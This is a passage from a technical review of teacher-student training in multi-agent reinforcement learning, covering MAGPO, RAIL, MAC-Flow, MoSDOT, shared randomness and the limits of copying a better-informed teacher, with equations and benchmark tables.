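The proof is short. After the reset, $\mu_k$ equals $\pi_k$, so the old learners are themselves one of the product policies that step 3 considers. The new learners must therefore fit the improved guider at least as well:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \hat{\mu}_k) \leq D_{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \hat{\mu}_k).$$

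Substituting the formula for $\hat{\mu}_k$ and cancelling $Z(s)$ gives

$$\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{k+1}}[Q(s, \mathbf{a})] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[Q(s, \mathbf{a})]\big) \geq D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k) \geq 0.$$

The new learners therefore choose actions that are at least as good on average in every state, judged by the old policy's values. By the performance difference lemma, a standard result, their total return is also at least as high as the old policy's.

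The theorem does not guarantee an optimal policy. In Ye and colleagues' game, a team that always plays the second action has zero probability of playing the first. The update multiplies that probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, which leaves it at zero, so the team would earn 5 forever.

### Which way round to measure the mismatch

Step 3 uses the reverse of the usual distillation loss. Suppose that in the number game the guider plays 3, 3, 4 half the time and 4, 3, 3 the other half. Under the usual loss, $D_{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$, the learners must cover both combinations, so the team again succeeds only half the time.

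The divergence $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$ penalizes the learners for doing anything the guider does not do. The combination 3, 3, 3 has zero probability under the guider, so any chance of playing it makes the divergence infinite. The best product policies are the two fixed plans, which each have a divergence of 1 bit and succeed every time.

MAGPO's practical loss keeps this direction but loses some of the benefit. In the theorem, agent 3's target depends on what the new agent 1 will do, but in the practical loss it depends on what agent 1 did in the recorded data, when the guider was in control. If the guider opened with 3 and 4 equally often, the effects of the two cases on agent 3 cancel out, and it keeps mixing.

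The reversed loss still helps once the data are uneven. Suppose the guider opened with 4 in 60% of the data and completed the sum with 98% probability each time. Agent 3 then learns to choose the matching number 69% of the time under the reversed loss, compared with 60% under the usual loss. A small preference therefore grows faster under the reversed loss, but something else has to create it.

### The working algorithm

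Exact resets are impractical for large networks, so MAGPO lets the guider stay slightly ahead of the learners. For each action in the data, a parameter $\delta > 1$ sets the allowed range of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{\delta} < \frac{\mu_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})}{\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)} < \delta.$$

The guider minimises a modified PPO loss, averaged over agents and steps:

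$$L_{guider} = -\min\big(\rho_i\,\mathrm{Adv},\ \bar{\rho}_i\,\mathrm{Adv}\big) + m_i\, D_{KL}(\mu_i \,\|\, \pi_i), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i^{old}},$$

$$\bar{\rho}_i = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(\tfrac{\mu_i}{\pi_i}, \tfrac{1}{\delta}, \delta\big)\,\tfrac{\pi_i}{\mu_i^{old}},\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon\Big).$$

The outer clip is the ordinary PPO limit on a single update. The inner clip removes the incentive to move the guider's probability for an action further from the learner's once their ratio reaches its bound. It cannot pull the guider back if the learner has fallen behind, but the KL term can. The mask $m_i$ is 1 when the ratio is outside its range and 0 otherwise, so the KL term applies only when the ratio is out of range.

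Each learner minimises

$$L_{learner} = D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \mu_i) - \lambda \min\big(\rho_i^{\pi}\,\mathrm{Adv},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i^{\pi}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{Adv}\big), \qquad \rho_i^{\pi} = \frac{\pi_i}{\mu_i^{old}}.$$

The first term trains the learners to copy the guider. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, trains them directly on reward, using the guider's data. This works only because the guider stays close to the learners, so its data resemble what they would have gathered themselves.

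The working algorithm departs from the theorem by estimating advantages from samples, taking gradient steps instead of solving each problem exactly, and replacing the reset with the ratio bound. It also updates all the learners at once with shared parameters. Li and colleagues note that updating them one at a time would fit the theory better, but they saw no gain in performance.

Partial observation is the most serious departure from the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the learners can fit the guider separately in every state. But when two states look the same to an agent, it must use the same policy in both, and a change that helps in one may hurt in the other. Whether the change helps overall depends on how often each state occurs, which shifts as the team's behaviour changes. Any round could therefore make the learners worse, so the case for MAGPO under partial observation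 rests on experiments.

### How well does MAGPO work?

Li and colleagues ran 43 tasks in six environments, training for 20 million steps with ten random seeds per task. They compared MAGPO with three methods whose agents act separately: MAPPO, HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO that updates one agent at a time) and plain distillation. Their distillation method is MAGPO without the ratio bound, the mask and the reward term, so it differs from the original CTDS. They also compared MAGPO with two methods that keep central control after training, Sable and the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). Sable was also MAGPO's guider, and it received the agents' pooled observations, which can contain less information than the simulator's full state.

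The MAGPO paper reports that MAGPO beat every separately acting method on 32 tasks, and every method, including the central ones, on 20. Five of those 32 results are ties at the two decimal places shown in the results table. The gains were most consistent in Robotic Warehouse, where MAGPO led the separately acting methods on all 15 tasks.

The researchers designed another environment, CoordSum, to expose the correlation gap. At each of 100 steps, every agent sees the same target and step number and names a whole number. If the numbers add up to the target, the agents earn 2 points, or 1 if an opponent guesses the first agent's number from that agent's past choices for the same target. Because all the agents see the same things, no student has an information gap. They can also vary their play together without messages by using the step number as a shared signal.

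The table gives average scores, and win rates for the battles. The battles come from SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft tasks.

| Task | MAGPO | Plain distillation | MAPPO | Sable (central in use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoordSum, 3 agents, 10 numbers | 153.1 | 112.0 | 156.4 | 153.7 |
| CoordSum, 3 agents, 30 numbers | 156.6 | 76.3 | 158.1 | 125.0 |
| CoordSum, 5 agents, 20 numbers | 157.6 | 19.6 | 142.5 | 48.4 |
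| CoordSum, 8 agents, 15 numbers | 129.9 | 24.0 | 127.3 | 28.9 |
| Robotic Warehouse, mean of 15 tasks | 12.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| 10 marines v 11 | 98% | 80% | 39% | 83% |
| 5 marines v 6 | 34% | 15% | 28% | 59% |

Plain distillation does badly on CoordSum only partly because students have trouble copying their teacher. With five agents, Sable scored 48.4, so a student of a similar teacher had little good behaviour to copy. MAGPO, whose guider is the same kind of controller, scored 157.6, which suggests that keeping the guider's policy close to the learners' policies also helped the guider learn.

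MAPPO, which has no teacher, scored slightly higher than MAGPO on two of the four CoordSum tasks and was close behind on a third. The CoordSum results therefore show that an unconstrained teacher can be harmful, but they give little evidence that a constrained teacher is better than none. Robotic Warehouse gives stronger evidence that a constrained teacher helps, since MAGPO's average there is about 40% above MAPPO's.

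### Choosing the limit

A tight limit $\delta$ helped on CoordSum with five agents and hurt on a warehouse task with four robots. Li and colleagues explain that the CoordSum guider tends towards plans that separate agents cannot carry out. They say the warehouse guider's plans are easier to copy, so a tight limit mostly slows that guider down.

The number game shows how the limit can create the preference the learners need. Suppose agent 2 always says 3, and agent 3's learner says 3 with probability 60% and 4 with probability 40%. Without a limit, the guider's agent 3 completes the sum whatever agent 1 says, so agent 1 has no reason to prefer 3 or 4, and the team may never settle on a plan.

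With $\delta = 1.2$, the guider's agent 3 can complete the sum at most 67% of the time after agent 1 plays 4 and at most 48% of the time after it plays 3, so agent 1 now does better by playing 4. As agent 1 shifts towards 4, agent 3's learner shifts towards 3. This increases the advantage of playing 4, and the shift continues until the team always plays 4, 3, 3.

The best value of $\delta$ thus depends on how much of the guider's advantage the agents can reproduce, which developers rarely know in advance. In the experiments, $\delta$ affected performance more than any other new setting. The weight $\lambda$ on the reward term mattered less, although a well-chosen value helped. Adding the same reward term to plain distillation helped little, because the teacher's data differed too much from what the students would do.

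MAGPO's performance also depends on the quality of its guider. In a navigation task with ten agents, MAT performed much worse than Sable, and MAGPO did poorly with MAT as its guider. In a large warehouse with eight robots, MAT performed better than Sable and was also the better guider.

Another experiment tested whether the limit helps when the deployed networks are small. On a five-unit SMACv2 task, the experimenters shrank only the separate agents' networks and kept the guider and critics at full size. MAGPO beat plain distillation at every size, and its lead grew as the networks shrank. A small network is another reason a student may be unable to follow its teacher, and the ratio bound restricts the guider whatever the reason. Both methods passed on more from the large networks than MAPPO did, because MAPPO's critic supplies only value estimates.

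*ACPO* (2026) argues that methods in which a joint policy gathers the data cannot be used in many real systems, because the action space is too large or communication too demanding. This objection applies to all these methods, and the paper names the Transformation and Distillation framework and MACPF among its examples. Having the agents choose in turn avoids listing every joint action, but they still have to find out each other's choices before they act. This is easy in a simulator but may be impossible for robots that train in the field.

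### Hiding what the student cannot see

MAGPO lets its guider use extra information but limits how far that information can change the guider's actions. Another approach removes the extra information before it reaches the teacher's policy. Mammadov first described this approach for single agents in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), and later developed it with colleagues into Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning (RAIL).

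RAIL aims for the zero-gap condition described earlier, $a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$: given the student's observation $o^S$, the teacher's action $a^T$ does not depend on anything else in the teacher's observation $o^T$. To approach this, RAIL trains two encoders, networks that turn the observations into short vectors $z^T$ and $z^S$. A single policy acts on $z^T$ during training and on $z^S$ after deployment. The main loss works like a matching test. For a batch of $N$ moments, the encoders learn to pair each teacher vector with the student vector from the same moment:

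$$L_{match} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^T \cdot z_i^S / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_i^T \cdot z_j^S / \tau)}.$$

The full version averages this with the reverse, which starts from the student's vectors. Facts that only the teacher observes don't help find the match, so the encoders tend to leave them out. Two more terms bring matching vectors closer together and keep encoder updates from changing the policy's current behaviour.

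Each round of training has three stages:

1. The teacher acts, and the simulator records both observations at every step.
2. The encoders train on these pairs while the policy stays fixed.
3. The policy learns from reward while the encoders stay fixed.

Without the third stage, training on reward would lead the encoders to pass on useful information that only the teacher can see. In one test, an agent in the centre of a grid must reach a target corner that is visible only to the teacher. When reward could also change the encoders, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%.

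In the same task, Mammadov and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the target corner from the teacher's vector at the start of an episode. It was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A similar network recovered the agent's own position every time. Because RAIL's teacher could not identify the target corner at the start, it had to learn to search, and the student could copy that search.

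The table compares students on four tasks. SITT, the best of the earlier imitation methods on the maze and running tasks, penalizes the teacher for actions that are hard for the student to imitate. The last column shows results for PPO trained directly on the student's observations.

| Task | DAgger | SITT | RAIL | PPO without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target corner | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
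| Cross a maze with a narrow view | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect boxes using a camera | 84% | 49% | 98% | 78% |
| Run with half the image hidden (score) | −484 | 721 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

RAIL's students matched their teachers in the first two tasks, fell 1 percentage point short in the third and scored 117 points less in the fourth. When the experimenters gave the students of the other imitation methods the missing information, those students also came close to their teachers, which confirms that hidden information had caused most of their shortfall. SITT's penalty narrowed the gap partly by weakening the teacher, which scored 963 in the running task, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher.

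RAIL outperformed learning without a teacher only in the two tasks where the student works from images. In the other two, PPO alone also solved the task every time. RAIL doesn't formally guarantee that the encoders remove all the information the student lacks, and it needs paired observations of the same moments, which a simulator can easily supply.

All four tasks have a single agent, so the results don't show how well RAIL would work for a team. A team version would need a shared representation for each agent, covering only what that agent can infer. If each agent's policy acted on its own representation alone, the teacher would be a product policy and could have no correlation gap. But it would lose the benefit of choosing actions in turn, which lets MAGPO's guider find coordinated plans that separate learners miss.

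## What if there are several equally good ways to coordinate?

Suppose two agents each choose a number, and the team succeeds only if one chooses +1 and the other −1. Both agents know this, so neither lacks any information. The pairs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) are equally good, and the teacher plays each half the time.

Two simple ways of copying this teacher fail. If each student outputs a single number and trains on squared error, its best output is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0. The team then plays (0, 0), a pair that the teacher never plays and that never succeeds. If each student instead samples +1 and −1 as often as the teacher plays them, the two samples are independent, and the team gets a valid pair half the time. The correlation gap is 1 bit, as in the number game.

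A team in which agent 1 always plays +1 and agent 2 always plays −1 would succeed every time. MAGPO pushes a team towards one such plan during training, but it needs a simulator in which the teacher can keep adapting. Developers who have only recordings of earlier play can't use it, and the recordings may come from several teams with different habits.

### Learning from recorded teamwork

The main danger of learning offline, from recordings alone, is that a policy may choose an action that isn't in the recordings, with no trials to reveal the mistake. Teams face this danger even when each agent's action is in the recordings, because that combination of actions may not be.

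*AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure as the opposite-actions game. Suppose the recordings contain both valid pairs, which earn 1, and (+1, +1), which earns 0. In these recordings, each agent earned 0.5 on average when it played +1 and always earned 1 when it played −1. A method that scores each agent's actions separately therefore gives −1 the higher score for both agents, and the team plays (−1, −1), which is absent from the recordings and earns 0.

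Removing the failure from the recordings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reward is $-a_1 a_2$, the recordings show (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) equally often, and agent 1 assumes that agent 2 acts as it did in the recordings. Agent 2's average action is 0, so agent 1 expects a reward of 0 whatever it does and has no reason to prefer either action. If 60% of the recordings showed (+1, −1), agent 2's average would be −0.2, and agent 1 would learn to play +1. Agent 2 would learn to play −1 in the same way. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) analyses games like this, where the reward is a polynomial in the agents' actions. In one of them, this kind of learner can't find the best policy from data centred on (0, 0), even if the dataset is infinitely large, and more varied actions can make the result worse.

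One remedy is to update the agents in turn. In AlberDICE, each agent learns its best response to its teammates' current policies instead of their recorded behaviour, with a penalty for joint actions that are rare in the data. Once agent 1 favours +1, agent 2 learns to play −1, which makes agent 1 favour +1 more strongly. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a point where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. That guarantee is weak here, because two agents that each toss a coin also satisfy it. However, of the methods tested in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024), only AlberDICE and the paper's own method, which also updates agents in turn, reached an optimal policy in the opposite-actions game.

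### Turning noise into joint actions

Other recent methods first try to model all the behavior in the recordings. A conventional policy for continuous actions is a Gaussian, which has a single peak. A Gaussian with independent components, fitted to the two valid pairs, would put its peak between them at (0, 0). Diffusion models and flow models can represent several peaks, so they make better teachers for this kind of data.

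A flow model starts from a random noise vector $\mathbf{z}$ and moves it step by step until it becomes a joint action. In training, each noise vector is paired with a recorded joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and the points on the straight line between them are

$$\mathbf{x}_t = (1 - t)\,\mathbf{z} + t\,\mathbf{a}, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1.$$

A network $v$ learns the direction of travel by minimising

$$L_{flow} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(\mathbf{x}_t, t, \mathbf{o}) - (\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{z}) \big\rVert^2,$$

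where $\mathbf{o}$ contains all the agents' observations.

MAC-Flow, the method in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, trains such a teacher and distils it into separate agents. The teacher takes ten steps to produce a joint action. Each student $\mu_i$ produces its own action in a single step, using its own observation $o_i$ and its own part of the noise, $z_i$. The students minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[-Q_{tot}(\mathbf{o}, \hat{\mathbf{a}}) + \alpha \sum_i \big(\mu_i(o_i, z_i) - \tilde{a}_i\big)^2\Big],$$

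where $\tilde{a}_i$ is the teacher's action for agent $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the students' joint action. The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second keeps the students close to the teacher. Skipping the repeated steps made MAC-Flow about 14.5 times faster in use than earlier diffusion methods on the StarCraft tasks.

Giving the students noise doesn't remove the averaging problem. Suppose the teacher plays (+1, −1) when $z_1 > z_2$ and (−1, +1) otherwise. Agent 1 knows $z_1$ but not $z_2$, so the output that minimises its squared error is

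$$P(z_2 < z_1) - P(z_2 > z_1) = 2\Phi(z_1) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At $z_1 = 0$ the agent plays 0, and at $z_1 = 1$ it plays 0.68. Over all values of the noise, its actions spread evenly between −1 and +1. Agent 2's do the same, so the students rarely play anything close to a valid pair.

The MAC-Flow experiments include this game as a stress test. The teacher reproduced both valid pairs, but the students' actions were almost independent of each other and many fell near the centre. The value term could not correct this because MAC-Flow builds $Q_{tot}$ from local scores, which cannot represent payoffs like these.

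The value term does help when one plan is better than the others. In another of the paper's games, each agent chooses 0 or 1 and the reward is the sum of their choices. In almost all the recordings, one agent chooses 1 and the other 0. Only a few show the best pair, (1, 1). The teacher copied these frequencies, while the students mostly chose (1, 1). A follow-up kept the same rewards but increased the share of (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the recordings. As that share grew, the students' behaviour moved further from the teacher's but earned more reward, because they increasingly settled on (1, 1) while the teacher kept playing both pairs.

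Another way to avoid averaged actions is to make the students generative models too. *CoDiMAD* (Tao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a MAPPO teacher with a global view, records its successful and collision-free episodes, and trains a diffusion student to reproduce the range of actions the teacher took after similar local histories. These students did better than students trained to output a single action on three multi-robot tasks. In the opposite-actions game, such a student would play +1 or −1 instead of 0, but the team would still succeed only half the time because each robot samples separately.

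### Giving each plan its own share of the noise

MoSDOT, the method in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, keeps MAC-Flow's overall design but changes how the teacher pairs noise with recorded actions. MAC-Flow pairs them at random, so the same noise vector may lead to (+1, −1) in one training example and (−1, +1) in the next. At the start of the path, the network therefore does best by moving towards the average, (0, 0), and turning towards a valid pair later. An ideal flow would still end at a valid pair, but a real network that takes only a few steps can leave some actions between the valid pairs.

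MoSDOT decides in advance which noise leads to which plan:

1. **Group the recordings.** For each situation, the method groups the recorded joint actions into modes, each represented by one joint action $\mathbf{y}_k$. In tasks with continuous actions, it does this by rounding the actions to a grid. The share of recordings in mode $k$ is $b_k$.
2. **Divide up the noise.** Optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, assigns every noise vector to one mode. The cost is the squared distance between them, and mode $k$ must receive exactly a share $b_k$ of the noise.
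3. **Train the teacher.** The flow model trains as before, except that each noise vector always leads to its assigned mode.
4. **Distil.** The students train with the same loss as in MAC-Flow.

The assignment in step 2 has the form

$$\text{mode}(\mathbf{z}) = \arg\min_k \big(\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{y}_k \rVert^2 - g_k\big),$$

where the numbers $g_k$ adjust the size of each region until it has the right share. In the opposite-actions game with equal shares, the border is the line $z_1 = z_2$. If 70% of the recordings showed (+1, −1), the border would move so that this pair received all the noise with $z_1 - z_2 > -0.74$.

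This removes a fault in the teacher. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the teacher's joint actions are (0, 0) and the rest are divided equally between the valid pairs. Students that reproduce how often each action occurs, but choose independently, succeed with probability

$$2\left(\frac{1 - m}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{(1 - m)^2}{2}.$$

With $m = 0.2$, the teacher succeeds 80% of the time and the students 32%. With a clean teacher, the rates are 100% and 50%. MoSDOT can raise the students' rate to at most 50%, because they still have no way to agree on which pair to play. Reaching 50% also requires each student to commit to +1 or −1. Squared error alone would still teach the students the averaged actions above, since the clean teacher's choice depends on both agents' noise.

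### How well does MoSDOT work?

A landmark task isolates the teacher's fault. Each of three agents can head for either of two landmarks, and all eight combinations are acceptable, so independent choices do no harm. An action counts as valid if it points within 10 degrees of one of the agent's landmarks. The experimenters compared MoSDOT with ordinary flow matching and two other generative methods, IMLE and drifting. They also varied the teammates' noise to see how often this changed an agent's choice of landmark.

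| Teacher's method | Teacher's valid actions | Students' valid actions | Choices changed by teammates' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 85.7% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| IMLE | 99.1% | 78.4% | 12.9% |
| Drifting | 95.2% | 36.4% | 30.7% |
| MoSDOT | 98.3% | 97.1% | 0.2% |

The last column shows why a good teacher can produce poor students. Under drifting, an agent's landmark often depended on noise that only its teammates would have, so its student learned to head between the landmarks. Under MoSDOT, each agent's choice depended almost entirely on its own noise, so its student could learn to make the same choice.

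In the opposite-actions game, the MoSDOT teacher produced the two valid pairs cleanly, but its students still mixed them. In the same experiments, MAC-Flow's teacher produced many actions that fell between the pairs, whereas the MAC-Flow paper reports a teacher that reproduced both pairs well. How often ordinary flow matching produces these in-between actions may therefore depend on the details of training.

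The benchmark results are mixed, as the average scores in the table show. A perfect score in StarCraft is about 20. In Spread, where agents must cover landmarks without colliding, random play scores 0 and expert play scores 100. DoF and MADiff are diffusion methods.

| Method | SMAC, 15 datasets | SMACv2, 3 datasets | Spread, 4 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 12.2 | 7.2 | not reported |
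| MADiff | 13.8 | 12.4 | 49.2 |
| DoF | 15.6 | 14.0 | not reported |
| MAC-Flow | 15.6 | 13.1 | 65.8 |
| MoSDOT | 16.7 | 11.9 | 82.6 |

MoSDOT's biggest gain in Spread came from recordings of random play, where it scored 75.9 to MAC-Flow's 31.1. With expert recordings, which mostly show a single plan, it scored 104.4 to MAC-Flow's 101.7. This fits the idea that MoSDOT helps most when the recordings are varied. However, MoSDOT trained for 500,000 steps on Spread, while the MAC-Flow paper lists 200,000 for its own method, so longer training may explain part of the lead.

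MoSDOT trails MAC-Flow on SMACv2 almost entirely because of the battle between two Terran teams of ten, where it scored 9.4 and MAC-Flow scored 13.0. The 200,000 recorded examples of that battle contained 88,729 modes, so the grouping found little repeated structure. But having few modes does not ensure an improvement, since the method also brought no gain in the five-a-side Zerg battle, where the same number of examples contained only 2,380 modes.

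The extra computation is modest. On the landmark task, preparation took 279 seconds instead of 70, and the total time rose from 38.9 to 43.5 minutes. The deployed agents are no slower than MAC-Flow's.

### A random signal that every agent shares

The agents can agree on a plan without exchanging messages if they all receive the same random signal. In the opposite-actions game, let $h$ be a fair coin toss that both agents see. If it lands heads, agent 1 plays +1 and agent 2 plays −1, and if it lands tails they do the reverse. Every joint action is then valid, and each pair still occurs half the time. The team's policy is

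$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \sum_h P(h) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, h).$$

For any given $h$ the agents still act independently, but after averaging over $h$ their actions can be statistically dependent. Choosing among $K$ plans takes at most $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits of shared randomness at each step.

The agents can share the signal without anyone broadcasting it while the team is operating. Developers can give all the agents the same random seed, as MACKRL does during training, so that each agent computes the same $h$ at each step. The players can also draw a long sequence of random bits before the game, as in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), and use it to pick the same entry from a list of policies.

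The MoSDOT paper tests a version of this by splitting the teacher's noise into a part that all the students share and a private part for each student. With the same teacher as before, the students in the opposite-actions game mostly chose the two valid pairs. The paper reports results with the shared signal only for this game, so its effect on the benchmarks is unknown.

The agents also have to learn what the signal means. With the squared-error students described above, each agent's action rises with its own noise. If developers simply gave both agents the same noise, the agents would always play the same number, and the team would never succeed.

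Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, observed a similar effect in two parts of a single robot's policy, one choosing joint angles and the other hand positions. Sharing the noise could make the two parts choose the same route around an obstacle more or less often than chance, depending on how each part represented the movement. This effect differed by 90.3 percentage points between the two cases. Adding a shared random input that was not used to construct the training examples had essentially no effect, since the best prediction did not depend on it. Labels that identified the route in the training data worked reliably.

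Sharing a seed also has practical drawbacks. The agents must keep their step counters aligned, because if one counter is off, that agent's random bits no longer match its teammate's and the success rate falls back to about half. An opponent who obtained the seed could also predict the team's choices.

### What shared randomness cannot do

A shared signal contains no information about the state, so in the hidden-coin game, agent 2 would still be right only half the time, whatever the value of $h$.

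This also limits how agents can use the signal to choose between plans. The MoSDOT paper's general proof lets the probability of each plan depend on the team's joint observation. Separate agents can choose plans this way only if each can infer the relevant part of that observation. If a blocked aisle rules out one of two plans and only agent 1 can see the blockage, agent 2 can't learn from a seed set in advance that it should avoid that plan.

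The signal also doesn't raise the best return available to agents that remember their full histories. As with a randomising teacher, some sequence of signals does at least as well as the average, and developers could build that sequence into the agents as a fixed schedule. In the opposite-actions game, they could set $h$ to heads permanently, and the team would always play (+1, −1).

Shared randomness can raise the return when memory is limited. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example with two agents that have no memory and can't tell two states apart. If each independently chooses action A or B at random, the team loses $R/2$ per step on average, where $R$ sets the size of the rewards and penalties. If they use a shared coin flip to choose the same action, the average is 0. The paper proves that agents with enough extra memory can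 match any such team without the shared signal, but leaves open how much memory they need.

Shared randomness is therefore most useful when the team must stay unpredictable, when its agents have little memory, or when developers want to preserve the variety in the recordings. If only the reward matters and further trials are possible, the team can learn to settle on one plan, because when one agent happens to favor a plan slightly, the other has a reason to favor it too.

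*TeamFlowRL* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines recordings with further trials. Each agent first learns its own flow policy from the recordings and then improves it using the team's reward, with independent noise for each agent throughout. The trials improved the starting policy in all 51 combinations of task and dataset, by an average of 47.3%. In the StarCraft battle between teams of three marines, agents that started from poor recordings improved from 4.3 to 18.6. MoSDOT, which had no further trials, reached 16.4.

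## When is it better to learn from reward than to copy a better-informed teacher?

A teacher that already has all the information never demonstrates how to get it, so students can't learn to get it by copying the teacher, however closely they do so.

The tiger problem, a standard example in the study of decisions under uncertainty, shows how much reward an agent can lose by copying a better-informed teacher. The agent faces two doors, with a tiger equally likely to be behind either. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is.

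An all-knowing teacher opens the safe door at once and earns 10. It never listens, so a student that copies its actions opens a door at random and expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-100) = -45.$$

An agent that listens first earns 9.

Training on the student's own play, as DAgger does, doesn't fix the problem. If the student happens to listen, the teacher's next label is the safe door, so the student learns what to do after listening. But the label at the start of an episode is always to open a door. A longer memory doesn't help either, because the student acts before it has anything to remember.

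A student that copies action values does better here, but those values don't reflect the information gained by listening. The teacher's value for listening is $-1 + 10 = 9$, because the teacher will open the safe door next whatever it hears. Each door averages −45 for the student, so the student listens. If we add an action that has a reward of −0.5 and does nothing, the teacher's value for it is 9.5, so the student chooses it every time and never opens a door.

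### Signals that a central controller doesn't need

In teams, copying can also fail because the teacher has no need to communicate. Suppose that in the hidden-coin game agent 1 sees the coin and can raise an arm, which reduces the reward by 0.1. Agent 2 sees whether the arm is raised before calling heads or tails, and a correct call earns 1. A central controller uses the coin directly, so it never raises the arm and earns 1. Agents that copy it earn 0.5 on average, because agent 2 has to guess. Separate agents could average 0.95 if agent 1 raised its arm only for heads and agent 2 called accordingly.

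The information gap is 1 bit for the first teacher and zero for a teacher that signals. Making the signal free wouldn't solve the problem, because there would still be nothing to make the controller connect the arm with the coin.

Hanabi rewards this kind of signalling. A controller that pools the players' views has access to every hand, so it can pick the right card for each player without hints. Players therefore can't learn what a hint should mean by copying it, but they can learn this from reward, as the Simplified Action Decoder's scores show. This isn't easy, because a signal brings no reward until the receiver responds to it, and the receiver gains nothing by responding until the sender uses it consistently.

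### When is copying safe?

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* proves that copying a better-informed teacher can fail even in a problem with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. The failure remains however the data is gathered and whichever divergence is chosen from a broad family that includes KL.

The deterministic filter condition rules such cases out by requiring the agent's history to identify the state at every step, including the first. The episodes and computation needed for copying then grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without access to the state in training, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with how far back the agent must look to identify the state.

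The tiger problem fails this condition at the first step. Listening would identify the state, but the condition has to hold before the agent has listened.

For several agents, the paper assumes that each one can identify the state from its own information, including anything the agents share. With a further assumption about the shared information, the separate policies come close to an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The resources needed again grow polynomially. However, an equilibrium can be far from the team's best plan.

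Even when the agents' pooled histories identify the state, finding a loose kind of equilibrium is still PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The coin game is a small example of the difficulty, because agent 2's observations don't include the coin, although the pooled observations do.

*To Distill or Decide?* replaces the all-or-nothing condition with the average chance that an agent's best guess at the state is wrong. The smaller this chance is over an episode, the less reward a student can lose by copying the teacher. To test this on the tiger problem, suppose the agent hears one free sound before its first choice, and any later listening is equally reliable. After hearing that sound, the student opens each door as often as the teacher does in the cases where that sound is heard.

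| Sound before the first choice | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Copy's average | Best local policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (listening is always right) | 50% | −45 | 9 |
| Right 85% of the time | 15% | −18.1 | 6.2 |
| Right 99% of the time | 1% | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Always right | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, the best policy keeps listening until it has heard three more sounds pointing to one door than to the other. The policy copied from the teacher never listens again, even though it opens the wrong door about a quarter of the time.

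By contrast, an agent that learns from reward can do well with a short memory if its last few observations give it about as much information about the state as its full history would. It doesn't have to know the state, because reward teaches it how to act when unsure.

The two requirements differ when the environment changes randomly. If the tiger stays put, the chance of a wrong guess shrinks as sounds accumulate. It doesn't shrink if the tiger moves to a random door after every sound, because old sounds no longer help locate it. *To Distill or Decide?* proves that in such environments the mismatch between teacher and student can grow with the length of the episode, however long the student's memory.

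The paper's experiments trained three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid) to walk or run. Without added noise, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three and took less time than reinforcement learning. At the higher levels of random motor noise, reinforcement learning performed better than DAgger. A longer memory sometimes improved reinforcement learning but not DAgger.

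Students recovered part of the loss when their teacher had trained with more motor noise than the test environment's fixed level. The gain was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Such a teacher acts more similarly in similar states, so confusing two of them hurts the student's performance less. This wouldn't help in the tiger problem, where the two states require opposite actions and a teacher trained with noise still has no reason to listen.

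These are single robots whose tasks don't require them to look for anything. The results support copying the teacher when the agents can nearly work out the state and the environment is fairly predictable, but not for teams that need to scout or signal.

### Using the teacher only where it can be copied

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, combine imitation and reward in proportions that change from one state to the next. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely to copy the teacher from the student's observations. Where this auxiliary copy succeeds, the student imitates. Where it fails, the student learns from reward:

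$$L = w\,L_{imitation} + (1 - w)\,L_{reward}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha\, D_{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{auxiliary copy})}.$$

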